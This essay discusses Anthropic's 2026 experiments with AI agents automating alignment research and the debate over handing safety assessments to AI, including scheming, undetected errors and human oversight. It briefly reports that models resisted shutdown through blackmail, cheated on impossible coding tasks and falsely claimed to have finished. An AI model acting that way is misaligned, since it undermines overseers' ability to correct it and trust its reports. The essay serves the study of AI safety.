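These tests support the claim that the agents' methods work better than no training. They are weaker evidence that the agents outperform people, because the published comparison uses the benchmarks the agents had been optimising for, and the human ideas may have lost less of their effect on other tests than the agents' methods did. On deception, Petri gave the agents' winning method a score of 5.7 and a method from the middle of their ranking 5.4, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore brought no measurable improvement on that audit, although the top score is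 the one that beats the human ideas in the table. On prompt injection, the winning method did slightly better than the middle one, at 2.1 compared with 2.5.

The agents' methods also reduced the share of prompts on which models followed every instruction. The share fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only larger drops.

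### Directions from people

If the human ideas were much worse than the agents' own, agents that started from human ideas should do worse. The researchers tested this with 30 new runs that each began with one of the human ideas. The agents had to try the idea as written, and could then improve it or eventually abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose where to start.

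Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This conclusion is fair for this kind of problem, but the result also reflects well on the human ideas. Many of them had scored close to zero when untested, yet they were as good a starting point as anything the agents chose. The comparison is not conclusive, because the agents could drop an idea that wasn't working.

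The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in their refinements. The agents also depended on human research in every run, since they began by reading the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique.

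This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which directions from people helped a great deal. But those directions were vague, and they mainly kept nine agents from all doing the same thing. In August the researchers also gave each of five agents a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks, and the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. Detailed ideas may not keep agents' methods varied the way broad directions do, or variety may have mattered less because the published methods were already good.

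### Anthropic's own training as the baseline

One part of the August study used a much harder human baseline, the alignment training that Anthropic gives its own products. The researchers took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of that training and asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to correct all ten failures at once.

After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best method closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The agent needed about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production process.

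This comparison comes closer than the others to testing agents against the status quo process, and the agent nearly matched it. But the agent was working directly to improve its Petri score on these ten failures, so here Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's training also has to prepare a product for everything its users might do, so the figure of 15,000 compares the cost of a narrow job with that of a much broader one.

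### A more careful title

When Anthropic announced the study on 28 August 2026, the title said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later preprint drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers already know how to measure.

The preprint also changed the summary's description of the human researchers' work from "develop methods" to "develop one-shot methods". The launch version said that the agents' methods preserved general capability. The preprint says they "largely" preserved it, which better fits the drops in instruction-following.

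The most interesting change is to the argument that this kind of research is fairly safe to automate. The launch version's reason was that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The preprint instead refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". This is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and inspected only about 25 examples from each candidate, so fallible humans had already decided what counted as a fix.

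The main results did not change. In both versions, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the contest with people as a direct comparison, because the people could not iterate. They present it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The new wording mostly brings the title and summary into line with the body of the launch version.

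### What a fair baseline would need

The August study does well on some points in Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines. It reports who took part, how much time they had and what help they could use. Its weakness is that the two sides did different tasks, with one submitting a plan and the other running a research programme.

To compare skill, human researchers would need the same training code, scores after each attempt and number of attempts as the agents. Some of their pay should depend on the result, and they should include people from the leading AI companies, who Chen and colleagues think might have done better. Each side would then choose one method, and the organisers would train it several times and score it on a benchmark that neither side had seen. This would remove most of the advantage of taking the best of 150 scores.

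But equal numbers of attempts would hide a real strength of the agents, which is that they are cheap. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

which would pay a researcher at $150 an hour for less than six and a half hours. For a laboratory deciding how to spend its money, a fair contest would give both sides the same budget. On those terms, a researcher who manages only one or two attempts is a more realistic opponent than the complaint about iteration suggests.

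The most useful baseline would probably be researchers who direct agents themselves, since that is the obvious alternative to leaving agents alone. Neither experiment tested this. In the 30 runs that started from human ideas, nobody intervened later to say that an approach looked unlikely to work or that a benchmark was rewarding the wrong thing.

Even a fair comparison of this kind would cover only part of an alignment researcher's job. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments and making particular systems more aligned from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. In both experiments, people had done the conceptual work before the agents began. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that handing measurable problems to agents would give people more time for conceptual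 work. That is a good reason to use agents on measurable problems even if they are no better at them than people, but using agents for research without a measurable result needs a separate argument.

No outside team appears to have repeated either experiment, although Anthropic has published the code for both. The most similar later work is *Athanor* (2026), in which four agents did research on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one. These agents too mostly recombined known methods, and within an hour all four were building on the same public data. They noticed when their data had the wrong format or difficulty but seldom checked whether the answers in it were correct.

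## Whether human error justifies automating alignment research

The agents in Anthropic's 2026 experiments worked on problems that came with a score. Some researchers want to hand all alignment research to AI once it outperforms people. That would include work without a score, such as judging whether a new model is safe to release. They argue partly that human researchers are few, slow and often wrong.

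### The case for handing the work over

In 2023 an OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic and still favours the plan. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well, because that model can then work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

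In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that companies will use AI to build better AI very quickly. If making those systems safe still depended on people, who are "slow, and scarce", the work would probably not be finished in time. According to the publication Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025.

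Human researchers also make lasting mistakes. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud. The theory it supported guided the field for nearly 20 years.

Refusing AI's help is therefore also risky. Suppose a company will release a new model in a year whatever happens, and its researchers have time to test for only half the ways it could go wrong. AI agents that tested for the other half, even a little carelessly, would find problems that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research told Transformer that people "don't have better options" if progress speeds up.

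This argument depends on the deadline, since a later release would also give human researchers more time. Carlsmith thinks holding back AI development remains extremely important even if automation works.

The argument is also stronger for using agents than for putting them in charge. In Carlsmith's account, agents could do alignment research as well as the best experts while people still evaluated their work and stepped in when they saw a problem. In what he calls a "hand-off", people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A hand-off improves safety only if the agents are better at the work and at least as trustworthy as the people they replace. Trustworthiness is much harder to check, and researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

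### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how such a plan could fail. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they consider a plan inspired by proposals from Leike, Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer:

1. Researchers build agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming.
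2. The agents help to build safety cases for each new generation of agents, and do more of the research each time.
3. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks.

At every stage, the research has to produce an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming. This could be a formal safety case or one expert's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

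Mistakes can add up along this chain. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten assessments is about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI agents with no hidden goals could help produce a convincing but wrong assessment. They set aside the obvious failures, in which the agents sabotage the research or nobody finds a solution.

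### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it one.

The difficulty comes from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people won't help if most of them err in the same direction.

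One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about alignment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 test questions honestly. Counting the honest answers is crisp, but judging whether the model would also be honest about a mistake that might get it shut down is fuzzy.

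Assessments can also go wrong when they combine overlapping evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they may amount to a single piece of evidence. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would greatly understate the risk, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

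Giving agents the crisp tasks and leaving the fuzzy ones to people is harder than it sounds. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses seems to have a crisp task, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to present the results. Those decisions affect what anyone can conclude from its work.

### Why an agent's errors may be harder to spot

People make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to catch, even if the agent has no intention of deceiving anyone:

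- Developers train agents on human ratings, so agents learn to produce work that looks right to people. The errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test. Reviewers may not think to look for that.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters tend to make the same errors, which adds to the correlations that human research already has.
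- Agents produce far more research, so reviewers have less time for each paper and more ways for papers to overlap.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Training on human ratings is the most worrying of these, because more of it could make the remaining errors even harder to see. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, but no training process adjusts them after every rating. The odd mistakes seem easier to deal with, since a simple check can detect revealing file names once somebody has noticed the problem. But models can also pick up subtler clues in places a human reviewer wouldn't look.

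Current models already show early signs of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt blames such behaviour mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and doubts that it is intentional sabotage. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, partly because testers already know that an impossible task can't be completed.

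### Fewer errors but more of them undetected

Agents could make fewer errors than people and still leave more uncorrected. Suppose human researchers get 20% of their findings wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, while agents get 12% wrong but reviewers catch only a tenth of those. If reviewers correct every error they catch, 10% of the human findings and 10.8% of the agents' findings will still be wrong.

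| Per 1,000 findings | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 120 |
| Errors caught in review | 100 | 12 |
| Errors left undetected | 100 | 108 |

The agents make 40% fewer errors, but 10.8% of their findings are wrong after review, compared with 10% of the researchers' findings.

The reviewers would get the opposite impression. They would catch 100 errors in the researchers' work and 12 in the agents', and they wouldn't know about the rest. They could easily conclude that the agents were about eight times as reliable.

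The result depends on what share of the agents' errors reviewers catch. If they caught a fifth, 96 errors would remain and the agents would do better. The break-even point is one error in six. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a low catch rate but don't measure it, so it is unknown whether reviewers would catch enough errors for agents to do better in practice.

### Why trial and error may come too late

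Science has progressed despite a great deal of bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This mistake did little harm, and later experiments corrected it. Correcting mistakes through experiments works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

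In alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where researchers can try again if a mistake ruins a training run. Researchers may not get a second attempt if the mistake is in a safety case meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Trial and error works on today's models. Leike says earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and he reports that the blackmail rate has been close to zero in its models since September 2025. He also expects automated researchers to arrive through many small improvements, which would let companies adjust their safeguards along the way.

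The disagreement is about whether serious failures will appear first in weaker models, while the failures are still harmless. If they do, researchers can learn from them, as they did with blackmail. But some failures may appear only in models capable enough to hide them or to do irreversible damage, and then the assessment has to be right the first time. Leike himself calls current work "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

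### Human approval as the yardstick

Researchers can compare AI with human drivers by counting crashes, and with judges by checking whether released defendants come to court. Neither measure depends on a driver's or judge's opinion. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks often have no such outcome to check, so researchers ask people whether the AI's answer is good. Human judgement is then both the baseline for the comparison and the standard for scoring it.

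Suppose a panel of experts answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what certain experiments show, and gets 80 right. Nobody knows which 80. Researchers then score AI systems by how often they agree with the panel:

- An AI system that is right about all 100 questions agrees with the panel on 80, so it scores 80%.
- An AI system that copies the panel, mistakes included, scores 100%.
- An AI system that makes all the panel's mistakes and 20 more of its own also scores 80%, although it is right about only 60 questions.

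This test can't show whether an AI system judges better or worse than the panel, because it counts every disagreement against the AI.

This is a serious problem for anyone who cites human error to justify automating alignment research. People who judge this research poorly need more help with it, but their approval is also weaker evidence that the help is good.

Letting the AI system explain its answers could help if experts recognise good arguments. But an argument might change their minds because it is correct or merely because it is persuasive, and their approval looks the same in both cases.

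People's ability to judge each other's alignment research does not show that they can judge an AI system's. Carlsmith points out that they usually have extra evidence about a human colleague, such as good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. For example, a manager's review might catch innocent bugs in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so the review is enough only if the manager also has grounds to trust the employee. People have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

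### People checking an AI's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can oversee an AI system that knows more about a subject than they do. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers knew which was right.

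The participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots, they gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten did the research without AI help.

These are the shares of questions they got right:

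- GPT-4 alone: 75%;
- people who saw GPT-4's answer: 74%;
- people who saw its answer and the list of points to check: 73%;
- people without AI: 73%.

Anyone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%. If the 106 participants spent the full 20 minutes on each question, they did about 1,700 hours of research without making the answers more accurate.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The 39 participants in the second round also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for every right one.

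The bias is a plausible explanation but not the only one. A wrong answer to a hard legal question may have misleading evidence in its favour, which would fool an unbiased person too. To tell these explanations apart, some participants would have to do the research before they saw GPT-4's answer. The ten people without AI come closest to this, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw its answers. But two others did very badly, and with only ten people, the average for such a group could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

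In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people chatted with an older model that had got three quarters of the questions right. Chatting with it raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. This gives some hope for overseeing AI by having models argue both sides.

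The participants were non-expert freelancers, and the models date from 2023. Alignment researchers would surely do better at checking work like their own, and Leike relies on this when he says that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing. But the plan eventually requires people to assess work that is beyond them, or to trust agents to assess it, which would put the experts in much the same position as the freelancers.

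### Planted errors

Researchers can partly make up for not knowing which errors a paper contains by planting some themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team should have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can measure what share of them any kind of review misses. This test could show that AI reviewers are better than human ones, which can't be shown by having humans approve the AI's work.

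Planting errors in papers could also give a rough count of the real errors that nobody found. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors and also find 12 real ones in the same papers. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 24 in total, and about 12 remain.

But that holds only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. In the earlier example, the reviewers also caught 12 of the agents' errors, but that was a tenth of the total, so 108 remained. The estimate from planted errors would be only a ninth of that number. Training on human ratings could make the real errors harder to find than the planted ones, because it favours errors that people overlook. Planted errors are therefore more useful for showing that a review process is bad than for showing that it is good enough.

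Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other sources of known answers. The first is tasks that experts find easy to judge but non-experts find hard, so that non-experts can stand in for people overseeing a more capable AI. The second is finished research too recent to be in a model's training data.

### Human research has the same faults

Defenders of automation can reply that these problems are not unique to AI. Human researchers share assumptions and want their colleagues' approval, and their employers may be in a hurry to release a product. Bowkis and colleagues agree that undetected errors will get into safety assessments whoever does the work. Rejecting agents on these grounds would require showing that they are worse than people, and the five reasons are arguments for expecting that, not measurements.

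Unaided people would also be the wrong baseline, because Anthropic's alignment researchers already work with AI. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of their research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts.

The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who trusts a safety assessment simply because people wrote it, but it doesn't show that an agent's assessment is reliable. If people and agents both get about one finding in ten wrong, it may be sensible to delay the new model, whoever assesses it.

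### Better proxies and better oversight

Leike responds to the measurement problem by arguing that researchers can already measure progress in many parts of alignment, for example with performance gap recovered (PGR) and automated audits like Petri. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But he thinks agents can make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising by trying a great many and repeating the most interesting experiments.

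Repeating an experiment shows whether a result was luck, but not whether the experiment measured the right thing. If an honesty test is misleading, running it ten times will produce ten misleading results. Leike adds that researchers spend only a small fraction of their time judging what to measure. That is a good reason to expect that automating the rest of their work would save a lot of time, but a judgement made in one afternoon can determine the value of a year of experiments.

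Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating because experiments keep correcting them. Their record is much weaker in conceptual research, where they can only think about whether an argument is right. He therefore makes the sensible proposal to automate the experimental work first and use it to find out which ways of overseeing the conceptual work succeed. Tests with planted errors are experiments that could help show this, so agents could run many of them.

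Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for the hard tasks, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train them on similar but easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but checking whether it did requires a way to judge the hard tasks. They could instead use scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on work they couldn't judge unaided, for example by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods don't explain how to combine uncertain answers that overlap, as in the example of the ten papers.

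One suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would reduce both the amount of reading and the overlap between studies. But if the original papers all relied on the same false assumption, the new studies could get a perfect score by relying on it too.
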